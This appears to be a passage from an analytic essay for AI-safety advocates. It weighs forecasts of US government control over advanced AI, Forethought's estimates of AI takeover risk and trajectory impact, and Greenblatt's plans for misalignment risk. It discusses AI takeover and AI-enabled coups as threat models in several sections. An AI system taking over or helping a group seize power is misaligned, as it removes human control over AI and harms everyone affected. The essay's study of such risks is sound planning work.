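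The workshop followed the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants wrote their own estimates and reasons, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. They looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave final figures, which the organisers averaged. Unlike the older Delphi method, IDEA doesn't require consensus.

The average was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the answer a perfectly rational forecaster would give with all the available information. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%.

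The participants also divided the total among five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government needn't pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | The company gets funding and some legal protection | Congress would have to grant the money |
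| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Its laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster might demand quick action | Officials may not realise what a training run will produce |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival might develop very advanced AI | Companies are trying to build AIR-10 anyway |

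Participants put about two thirds of the probability on the consortium and the contractor, where the government would rely on private companies' staff. They also gave a 46% chance that a defence or intelligence agency would control the project if there was one, which makes the overall chance about 16%. Advocates would find such an agency harder to approach than a civilian department.

Participants thought a government-led project was less likely than the historical data suggested. The data covered 35 American innovations in five overlapping classes, and the government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of past developments in AI. A statistical tool that weighted all five classes equally estimated a 59% chance of a government-led project, with an interval from 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates slightly because of these data. Three hours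 of evidence and argument did little to settle the disagreement, since participants' first estimates predicted their last ones almost perfectly.

The 34% shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the earlier 28%. Anderson-Samways supplied cases for the earlier estimate and helped run the later one, and both draw on much of the same history. There is also little evidence about how accurate such methods are over a decade. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found two studies suggesting that Delphi forecasts can be accurate over such periods, but they accept that the true uncertainty could be even wider than the participants' ranges.

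The 34% estimate assumes that somebody in the United States will build advanced AI by 2035. If the chance of that is 80%, the chance that a US government project will build it by then is 27%. The workshop also left out cases where a government acquires a system after a company has built it, or leads a later project to build something more powerful. Several participants thought officials might care more about those later systems.

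### What the prediction platforms ask

Unlike a single workshop, prediction platforms can update their figures as events occur. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, hosts the question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), which covers control of any US AI company or project before 2029. In autumn 2025, the 82 people who had answered it put the chance at 20%. By June 2026, the figure was 23%.

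Kalshi, an exchange where people trade with real money, has a similar market with a deadline one year later. It pays out if a private AI company or project comes under the US government's "operational control" by the end of 2029, according to Octagon AI, a site that analyses such markets. The price implied a 40% chance in June 2026. It had been 37% in March, according to PredictMarketCap, which tracks market prices.

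The extra year explains part of the gap between 23% and 40%. If the chance of a takeover is the same every year, 23% by the end of 2028 corresponds to about 31% by the end of 2029. The rest may be noise. Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts traded in the history of the Kalshi market, each with a payout of a dollar. In April the price dropped nine points and regained them two days later, for no reason that anyone identified.

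Neither wording requires the company to be a major one, so government control of a small start-up with a useful military product could satisfy both while the largest companies carried on as before. The figures could also understate state dominance, because a government can overrule a company's most important decisions without taking control of its operations.

Manifold's play-money betting market *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has more careful definitions, which separate "hard" from "soft" nationalization of US companies by 2030. Hard nationalization requires the federal government to own a majority of a company and its votes, or to exercise comprehensive control. Signs of comprehensive control include making all the staff federal employees and classifying all the research. In September 2025, bettors gave a 47% chance of hard nationalization for at least one frontier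 company, meaning one that trains very large and expensive models.

Under this market's definition, soft nationalization requires federal control in two of three areas: management, operations and finance. A single measure is enough to qualify in each area. Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority would qualify for management, and a duty to share technical research with federal agencies before publishing it would qualify for operations. A company under just those two measures could still choose its own products, executives and investors, so much of what meets the definition is closer to strict regulation.

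A government shareholding counts only if it exceeds 25% of the votes or carries special veto rights, so the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered would not count by itself. A duty to share profits with the government would also cover finance. In September 2025, bettors gave soft nationalization of any frontier company a 78% chance. CoinRithm's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* shows almost the same figure for June 2026, from 12 forecasters.

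| Event | Deadline | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| US government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10, if it is American (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) | End of 2035 | 34% (2025) |
| Government control of any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | End of 2028 | 23% (June 2026) |
| Operational control of any private AI company or project (Kalshi, in Octagon AI) | End of 2029 | 40% (June 2026) |
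| Hard nationalization of any frontier company (Manifold) | Start of 2030 | 47% (September 2025) |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company (CoinRithm) | Start of 2030 | 79% (June 2026) |

These figures are hard to reconcile. A government that had nationalized a frontier company would almost certainly have operational control of it, so hard nationalization shouldn't be more likely than operational control. The different dates may explain some of the gap, but the more likely explanation is that the forecasters were a dozen people with nothing at stake. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* reproduces another Manifold market, which had 39 forecasters and stood at 65%. More people contributed to the Metaculus figure than to any of these markets, and a planner should give it more weight.

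Metaculus has also asked who will develop "transformative AI". Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that in 2025 its forecasters gave a government project a 13% chance, well under half of the workshop's figure. Individuals have made much bolder predictions. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that there would be some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### Power to intervene and time to use it

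People who expect state control usually start, as Forethought does, from governments' superior force. This argument is about what governments could do, not the forecasters' question of what they will do. As defined here, a government that can overrule a company is dominant even if it chooses not to. The White House with its daily reports would therefore count as dominant, although it fails the workshop's test. The probability of state dominance could be far higher than 34% without contradicting the workshop.

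*Soft Nationalization*, an essay from Convergence Analysis, argues that a government might get the control it wants over AI without ever owning an AI company. It predicts that national security concerns will lead the US government to take more control step by step, and calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic because the AI industry is unlike any that governments have nationalized before. The industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and it affects the whole economy.

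According to a comment in the discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, if the government can already keep the technology from China and use it for defence, ownership adds little except legal and political trouble from an official's perspective. The comment also suggests that people who study AI safety expect full nationalization partly because they are thinking about superintelligence, while policymakers are thinking about this year's security problems. Full nationalization would presumably become more attractive to policymakers if they came to share the concerns about superintelligence.

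The argument from force and the argument for gradual control both depend on officials acting in time. In the workshop, four of the eleven participants thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had organised its own project. It might also attract little attention, since faster research inside a company looks less alarming than a new weapon. If research on algorithms then runs ten times faster, a government that takes six months to respond will miss progress that used to take five years.

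Government slowness is a stronger reason to doubt a government-led project, which has to begin before the system exists, than to doubt regulation or soft nationalization. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it and officials had seen why it mattered. That would still be state dominance, as long as neither the company's leaders nor the system itself had become too powerful to overrule by then.

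### What the US government did in 2026

During its dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". No American firm had received that label before, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, and observers saw it as an attempt to punish or even destroy the company. One market's estimate of what Anthropic would be worth when it went public fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, but recovered within a day or two.

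The government has had mixed results in court. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

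The designation gives officials no say over what Anthropic trains or releases, so it is weak evidence of control. The appeals court's reasoning may matter more, because any company that can still alter a model after the military starts using it poses the same supposed risk. That gives officials a motive to insist on their own copies, and possession of the model is half of the workshop's definition of a government-led project.

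The temporary restriction on Fable 5 is better evidence for state dominance, because the government overruled a company's decision about a finished model. It also shows how much a forecast can depend on its wording. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* includes in its definition of control the power to override the company's leaders on deploying AI models. A strict reader might say that the restriction had already demonstrated that power. Yet the market stood at 14% in April 2026, with only four people trading.

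Government shareholdings in AI companies have so far led to more discussion than control. In June, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, but Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in early July that Anthropic had not followed OpenAI's example.

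The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September, is mild because its commitments are voluntary. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

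A company that broke these promises would not be breaking a law, so the accord falls short of regulation backed by force. But it does give officials regular contact with the companies and some idea of what happens inside them, which they would need to intervene in time. The standards are due four months after the signing of the accord. That is quick for a government, but at AIR-10's pace, four months would bring more than three years' worth of research.

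### Probabilities a planner can use

No forecasting platform has a question about the mildest degree of state dominance, in which private companies build advanced AI under rules that a government can enforce, so a planner has to estimate its likelihood mainly from argument. Estimating the three degrees separately makes it easy to count the same future twice. To avoid this, a planner can first estimate how likely the strongest form of control is, then how likely that form or a weaker one is.

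A probability of about 25% seems reasonable for a government-led project. The workshop's 34% is the most careful estimate. The historical rate is close to that figure but not independent of it, and the 13% on Metaculus is much lower. Nothing the US government did in 2026 looks like the start of such a project, and AI has kept advancing while the government waited.

Soft nationalization or something stronger has to be more likely than the stronger forms alone, which have a 25% chance. The Metaculus and Kalshi questions suggest a roughly 30% to 40% chance of a government takeover of a company by the end of 2029, and advanced AI might come later. Manifold's 79% is too high to use here because it includes strict regulation. An estimate of 50% lies between these figures, and subtracting the 25% for stronger forms leaves 25% for soft nationalization alone.

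Including regulation backed by force might bring the total to 70%. Governments' superior force is a reason for a higher figure, but most commitments in 2026 are voluntary, which is a reason for a lower one.

| Degree of control when advanced AI arrives | This degree or stronger | Plausible range | This degree alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led project | 25% | 10–40% | 25% |
| Soft nationalization | 50% | 30–70% | 25% |
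| Regulation backed by force | 70% | 50–90% | 20% |

These estimates are judgements, and the last row has the weakest support. They apply to advanced AI developed in the United States by about 2035. Allowing for a Chinese lead would raise the total a little, because the Chinese state already directs its companies closely. If China has a one in ten chance of developing advanced AI first, and its government would certainly be in control, the total rises from 70% to 73%. The group should also move some probability to its seizure column for cases where officials use a government project to take power for themselves.

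A few events would justify revising the table's estimates quickly. A law requiring federal permission for large training runs would raise the estimate in the second row, and probably the third. Congressional funding for a consortium of laboratories would raise the first. If a company released a powerful model against the government's explicit wishes and faced no consequences, all three estimates should fall.

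The government, tail and company programmes are each best at some probabilities within the 50% to 90% range for any state control. Better forecasts may not narrow that range much, so the six would probably learn more by checking their estimates of what each programme can achieve.

They must also use the same definition when estimating probability and impact. Suppose they decide that only soft nationalization or a government-led project counts as "state-led". They lower that column to 50%, raise the company-led column to 45%, and leave the rest of their original table unchanged. The company programme's expected value rises from 3.45 to 5.25, far ahead of the others. But the company-led column now includes tightly regulated companies, where the group had estimated that the company programme would do 1 unit of good, not 10. Including those cases in the average lowers the entry from 10 to 6 and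 returns the expected value to 3.45.

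## Estimates of where effort counts most

Published estimates of leverage mostly compare how much an hour of work would achieve if advanced AI arrives in one, ten, or twenty years. The six advocates would rather know how much it would achieve if governments are in charge, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate. These estimates still help them, because governments are more likely to be in charge if AI arrives late.

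### Two kinds of impact

The most detailed estimate is in a research note that Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill wrote for Forethought in January 2026. They compare cases in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies probably does this first, in a world much like the present one. By 2035, other companies, China or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead.

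Taylor and MacAskill call the benefit of making an AI takeover less likely "takeover impact" and the benefit of improving a future without one "trajectory impact". Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

Work to prevent coups that use AI counts as trajectory impact, so the group's tail programme belongs there.

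All four terms change with the date AI arrives. Advocates can probably reduce the risk of takeover most if it arrives early, because the risk is higher then and fewer people will have worked on it. If it arrives later, advocates' resources have more time to grow. Taylor and MacAskill put the past growth of the effective altruism community, to which many of these advocates belong, at 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other funders would probably have noticed the problem by then too, which leaves less for any one group to add.

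The chance of avoiding a takeover is probably higher if AI arrives late. In that case, progress after AI research is automated would probably be slower, since building chip factories takes longer than improving software, and institutions would have more time to react.

### The value of a future without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated this value by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that AI systems haven't taken over and that the dangers in the rows above it didn't happen. The product is roughly the chance of a near-best future.

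| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
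| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. A failure of reflection could mean people locking in their values before thinking them through, and a failure of bargaining would leave groups with different values unable to make good deals. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, so the printed 0.14 appears to be an error, but the figure for 2035 is still much higher.

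Taylor built the first row from separate guesses about which country gains a lead so large that nobody can resist it. In the 2027 case, the United States has an 85% chance of gaining that lead, and a coup then has a 22% chance. China has a 10% chance of gaining it, and extreme concentration of power then has a 50% chance. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.237, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. The sum is 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.205 in the 2035 case and 0.35 × 0.07 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.275 in the 2045 case. The total changes little across the three cases, but most of the risk comes from an American coup in the 2027 case and nearly all of it comes from Chinese dominance in the 2045 case.

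The group's tail programme ranks first only if the chance of a seizure is at least 4.9%. Taylor's estimate of the American part of the risk is about 19% if AI arrives in 2027, 5.5% if it arrives in 2035 and 2.5% if it arrives in 2045. The programme therefore ranks first by a wide margin in the 2027 case and narrowly in the 2035 case, but not in the 2045 case. Taylor's figures cover roughly a century, whereas the group was considering a seizure around the time AGI arrives, so they probably overstate the risk the group has in mind. If the Chinese part of the risk were included, the programme would rank first in all three cases, but the group has only six people and no contacts in Beijing, so it can do little about that part.

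### What the ratios mean for a planner

Dividing the 2035 value by the 2027 value gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. Forethought's range of 30 to 50% comes from these two ratios. Dividing the 2035 value by the 2045 value gives 1.93 for Taylor (1.75 after correcting Taylor's slip) and 1.58 for MacAskill.

Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points in the 2027 case, 1 point in the 2035 case and half a point in the 2045 case. Multiplying these reductions by Taylor's values gives 0.42, 0.27 and 0.07, and multiplying them by MacAskill's gives 0.088, 0.068 and 0.022. The 2027 case has the most leverage under both sets, but the choice also depends on how likely each date is. The 2035 case is the better one to plan for if it is at least 1.6 times as likely as the 2027 case on Taylor's values, or 1.3 times as likely on MacAskill's.

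Forethought gives different advice to researchers and policymakers than to funders. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would reduce the risk by enough to justify focusing on AI arriving early. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives very soon, the field will be shorter of people than of money, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Slower progress might also let funders pay for safety research by AI systems, which, unlike human staff, don't need to be recruited or trained.

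For trajectory work, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend planning for dates around 2045, because the world is then more likely to have avoided a takeover and they can't tell whether the possible improvements are larger or smaller. Based on Taylor's figures, preventing an American coup seems to be an exception. If the tail programme removed the same fraction of that risk in every case, it would prevent 3.4 times as much of it in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case. The future it saved would be worth about a fifth less, so it would do 2.7 times as much good. To offset this, the chance of avoiding a takeover would have to be 2.7 times as high in the 2035 case, and it isn't clear that even Taylor and MacAskill, who are pessimistic about early arrival, think the difference is that large.

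The two authors rank the dates similarly, but MacAskill's values are much lower, mainly because of the row on good values. He gives some weight to the idea that only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would qualify. This disagreement matters little when a planner compares dates, but a lot when the planner chooses between kinds of work. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80%, then in the 2027 case, adding 0.01 to the value of the future is worth about four times as much as cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point on Taylor's figures, and about 18 times as much on MacAskill's. Neither author estimates how hard either change would be to achieve.

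Taylor and MacAskill's agreement about 2035 and 2045 is also weaker than it looks, because they reach it for different reasons. Taylor prefers 2035 largely because reflection goes better then (55% against 40%), while MacAskill sees almost no difference in reflection and prefers it because of people's values (19.5% against 13.7%). MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the reflection row, and Taylor calls the numbers in three of the four rows "illegible guesses". Both warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the 2027 case first. If Taylor had used the 2035 figures for values and reflection in the 2027 case, changes of 8 and 5 percentage points, nearly the whole gap would have closed.

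### Late arrival and access to governments

Taylor and MacAskill of Forethought favour early dates partly because they think government control becomes more likely the later AI arrives. They expect people in AI safety to find it harder to reach the decision-makers in a government project than to reach the heads of AI companies today, even with extra years to make political connections. Many of those people now work at or with the leading companies, so a company is more likely to take up their ideas. If China takes the lead, Taylor and MacAskill expect people in AI safety to have even less influence.

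They put no figures on this loss of access, but the group's table can help illustrate its possible effect. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early and a 75% chance of arriving late. If it arrives early, governments have a 40% chance of being in control and companies 55%. If it arrives late, the chances are 80% and 15%. A seizure has a 5% chance either way. These invented figures average out to the original 70%, 25% and 5%, and the entries for each programme stay the same.

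| Programme | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2.15 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Company | 6.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 |
| Tail | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.50 |
| Broad | 3.70 | 3.30 | 3.40 |

The company programme is best if AI arrives early, and the government programme if it arrives late. The tail programme has the highest average, although it is best for neither date. Early arrival gives the group nearly twice the leverage of late arrival (6.15 against 3.35), because its friends at the two companies are more likely to be near the important decisions.

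That advantage depends on spending the money in time. If AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, about a year from now, only the first third of a three-year budget can help before then, and the company programme's 6.15 falls to 2.05. To keep any advantage, the group would have to spend about 54% of its money before the decisions that matter for early arrival are made.

A later government might also be easier to persuade. Delaney points out that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules has a reason to plan for later dates. In the group's table, the government programme would have to do 7.5 units of good under state control, instead of 4, for late arrival to match early arrival. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord agrees that a later date makes national or international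 projects more likely to displace companies. He finds this more encouraging than Taylor and MacAskill do, because by then mass unemployment could make slowing AI down popular with voters, and options that look unavailable today could become available.

People who agree that governments gain control over time disagree about how this affects an advocate's leverage. Taylor and MacAskill focus on access to the people in charge, and Ord on how far public opinion might push those people. An advocate with good contacts and no public following loses more from growing government control than a campaign with a million supporters does.

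### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts futures by political will, or how far people in power will go to keep AI safe. More political will allows more time for safety work. The table also includes a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. The probabilities and risks are Greenblatt's, as reported in a critique by Charbel Raphael. The last column is each plan's probability multiplied by its risk.

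| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Probability | Risk of AI takeover | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | A leading AI company, using its lead over rivals | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
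| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |

The total risk is about 38%, and more than half of it comes from Plan D. Plans A and B, which need governments to act, account for only about 4% of it. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies have a critical role.

The arithmetic supports part of this. Cutting the risk under Plan D by a tenth would lower the total by about 2 percentage points, nearly 60 times as much as the same proportional cut under Plan A. But a one-tenth cut would lower the total by 1.1 points under Plan E and only 0.5 under Plan C, so contribution to the total can't be the whole reason for choosing C over E. The rest of the reason is probably that a safety technique helps only if somebody at the company uses it, and under Plan E almost nobody would. Greenblatt thinks the task under Plan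 E is to create political will.

A scenario can be worth promoting even if it is a poor one to prepare for. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.38 points. A project that doesn't change the probabilities would have to cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to about 44.2% to achieve the same reduction. For a technical researcher, that may be easier than shifting the probabilities, though perhaps not for a diplomat.

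Greenblatt has also worked on promoting the best scenario. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, Greenblatt and five others wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors recommend this scenario rather than predict it, and think it plausible enough to aim for.

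Charbel Raphael doubts that the US government could spend one to three years on safety under Plan B while China was catching up. Greenblatt replied briefly, raising the possibility of sabotaging Chinese AI companies. Charbel Raphael then asked the AI model Claude to reconsider the 13% risk and got an estimate of about 27%, with a range from 15% to 45%. This is weak evidence, and because Plan B is unlikely, the higher figure would add only 1.4 percentage points to the total. The same objection would apply more strongly to Plans C and D, where a company's lead over its rivals may be only months.

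Greenblatt gives the two government plans, A and B, a combined 15% chance. This is compatible with a 70% chance of state dominance, because a government can have complete control of AI and still race ahead. If both figures are right, and Plans A and B happen only under state dominance, then dominant governments would secure a lot of time for safety in only about one in five cases.

In the other cases, safety would depend heavily on the people building the systems, many of whom would still be company staff, even in the government-led projects that the 2025 workshop considered most likely. The six may therefore have been too pessimistic in assuming that the company programme would do just 1 unit of good in a state-led future. If it did 2, its expected value would rise from 3.45 to 4.15, comfortably above the tail programme's.

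### Choosing a date to plan for

Delaney considers many of the same arguments as Taylor and MacAskill and suggests that the AI safety field should perhaps plan around the 30th percentile of arrival dates, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. This would give more weight to early arrival without planning only for it.

Several of Delaney's reasons for concentrating on early dates concern neglect and how well people can predict the near future. Another depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 40% risk of disaster, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 5% risk. The overall risk is 12%, but two thirds of it comes from early arrival. People who are fairly optimistic overall may therefore have more reason to concentrate on early dates. Delaney also expects switching from early dates to later ones to be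 easier than the reverse, since a late arrival leaves time to change plans. Community building is an exception, because ten years of work can't be compressed into the last two.

Forecasters place the 30th percentile in quite different years. According to *Timelines to what?*, Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. A straight line between those points puts the 30th percentile in spring 2029, just within the group's three years. Ord gives a 20% chance within five years and a median of 2038, which puts it around 2033. Not all of the gap is disagreement, because Ord is forecasting AI that transforms the world, which may take longer than automating AI research.

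Delaney grants that, in theory, people should weigh their impact at every date when AI might arrive, and that different people should specialise in different dates. In Delaney's view, work inside AI companies can be useful even if AI arrives very soon, US government policy matters at almost any date, and work on Chinese policy or on middle powers matters more if AI takes longer. Benjamin Todd made a similar point about careers to Qureshi (2026), saying that a fresh graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage, so they needn't both plan for the earliest date. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national offices, which is worth more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because some of them may have reached important positions by then.

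In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord wants the field as a whole to cover every plausible arrival date for AGI, so that individuals don't have to. He accepts that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that society is least prepared for it, but he doesn't think everyone should therefore stick to quick projects. A five-year project that would do ten times as much good as a quick one if finished in time is still the better choice, even if the risk of finishing too late halves the good it can be expected to do. Ord also lists minimising regret among the common mistakes in planning. People may feel like a "chump" if AI overtakes their project, but they could still have been right to choose it at the time.

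Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should still focus on early arrival. They disagree partly about dates. On Greenblatt's forecast, a five-year project that began in early 2026 had about an even chance of finishing too late, so it had to be about twice as good as a project that takes effect immediately. On Ord's forecast, the chance was one in five, so it had to be only 1.25 times as good. Options often differ by more than that, so the forecasts alone won't decide many cases.

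The rest of the disagreement is about leverage. *Timelines to what?* summarizes Greenblatt's case as one of neglectedness, because world leaders will take more notice later, and tractability, because people already know roughly which companies, techniques and politicians will matter if AI comes soon. The essay gives work before 2029 a threefold weight, and those years would stay ahead even if the weight fell to about 1.7. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 internal survey by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question.

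Greenblatt has some sympathy for one counterargument, that a large share of effort should go to improving the future instead of preventing takeover, and that such work achieves more if AI arrives late. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively accept the second, so much of the dispute over dates depends on what kind of work a person does. The group's tail programme doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it aims to improve the future but the coup it is meant to prevent is more likely if AI arrives early.

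### Where the estimates agree

These writers all think that people who can do useful work against takeover now have good reason to focus on early dates, but none thinks every advocate should plan for the same year. Taylor, MacAskill and Ord also agree that a later arrival makes government control more likely. This matters for the group because it links government control, the most probable form of control, to the dates when the group's company contacts are least useful.

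Their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Delaney and Cotton-Barratt commented on Forethought's note, and Delaney in turn recommends the note and endorses Ord's argument for broad timelines. *Timelines to what?* takes its arguments for early dates from Greenblatt, who also endorsed in conversation its estimates of when the important decisions will happen. A mistake about how much influence advocates have could easily have spread through all of these works.

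The writers also belong to the community whose influence they are judging. They know from experience how easily they can reach people at AI companies, but they know far less about how a government project would treat them, so they may be overrating the contacts they already have. Neither Forethought's figures nor Greenblatt's come from measuring what past advocates achieved, and there is no figure for the judgement that matters most to the six, that a government project would be harder to influence than a company.

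## Betting on the futures where success is possible, and the errors this invites

The six advocates suspect that a government project would barely listen to them. If they became sure of it, they could argue that nothing they do could make state-led futures go well, so they should plan as if companies will stay in charge or a small group will try to seize power. Card players call this reasoning "playing to your outs".

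According to *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), an article from Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player should stop making the plays that look sensible, work out which card or situation could still win the game (an "out"), and play on the assumption that it will come. In the article's example, Craig decides that he must win now or lose, uses a damage spell on his opponent, and draws a card that deals the last three points. Without that card he would have lost, but he was going to lose anyway.

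Ice hockey coaches face a similar choice, because a team that is behind can swap its goalkeeper for an extra attacker. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* reports calculations by Asness and Brown that a team should do this with 5 minutes 40 seconds left if it is one goal down, or 11 minutes 40 seconds if it is two down. Coaches usually wait until the last minute or so, and Asness and Brown suspect they do this to protect their reputations. Advocates whose funders dislike failure may gamble too little for the same reason.

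Playing to your outs follows from expected value if all of an advocate's options would do equally well in the futures being ignored. Such a future adds the same amount to every option's score, so the advocate can leave it out. A lost card game meets this condition, because losing heavily is no worse than losing narrowly. State control doesn't meet it, because the four programmes in the group's table do between 0 and 4 units of good in the state-led future, which has a 70% chance. If the six ignored that future, the tail programme would lead the company programme by 0.75 instead of 0.05, and the broad programme's score would fall from 3.40 to 1.30.

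### The success curve

The usual case for concentrating on winnable futures assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases. Suppose success requires total effort to pass some unknown threshold. If current effort is probably far below or far above that threshold, a little more will almost certainly not change the outcome. Extra effort matters most in between, where success is about as likely as failure.

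On the standard version, the logistic curve, the gain from a little more effort is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the current chance of success. This is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.02 at 2% or 98%. To compare two futures, a planner multiplies the result by the probability of each:

- A likely future (90%) with a 2% chance of success: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.018
- An unlikely future (10%) with even odds of success: 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

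Effort therefore does more good in the unlikely future, provided that success is worth the same in both and an hour of work moves advocates equally far along each curve. But the likely future would come out ahead, with a score of 0.026, if its chance of success were 3% instead of 2%, and hardly anyone could tell those two chances apart.

The formula also holds only for small efforts, so betting on the futures where success is possible is better advice for a small group acting alone than for a movement. Suppose a whole field of researchers and campaigners could multiply the odds of success by 16 in whichever future it prepared for. In the unlikely future, the chance of success would rise from 50% to 94%, which adds about 4 percentage points to the overall chance. In the likely future, it would rise from 2% to about 25%, which adds 20 points. Once the field had prepared for the likely future,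 six more people would do nearly seven times as much good by joining it as by preparing for the unlikely one.

### The argument over "death with dignity"

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy. He thought humanity's chance of making advanced AI safe was so small that doubling it would still leave it near zero. To keep people working, he suggested they aim to improve humanity's log odds of survival. Every doubling of the odds counts the same on this measure, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

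This measure lets an optimist and a pessimist agree on how much a project helped, even if they disagree about how much danger remains. It is not useful for choosing between futures, because the first of those doublings adds one chance in a hundred of saving the world, while the second adds about one in six.

The essay also warned against planning around convenient but unlikely assumptions. Someone with a clever scheme may argue that everyone is doomed if it can't work, so they should act as if it will. Yudkowsky replied that if things do go well, it will probably be because some people kept planning for the world as it was, and so had the resources and judgement to exploit luck that nobody had predicted. People who have staked everything on one unlikely development are badly placed to take advantage of a different one.

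In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but thought that talk of dying would discourage people. A good Magic: The Gathering player in a bad position knows that most such games are lost, but keeps looking for an "out", a way to still win. Ladish didn't want people to bet on whichever scheme they happened to have, and thought advocates who know of no real outs should look for some, for instance by finding talented researchers or policies that would buy time.

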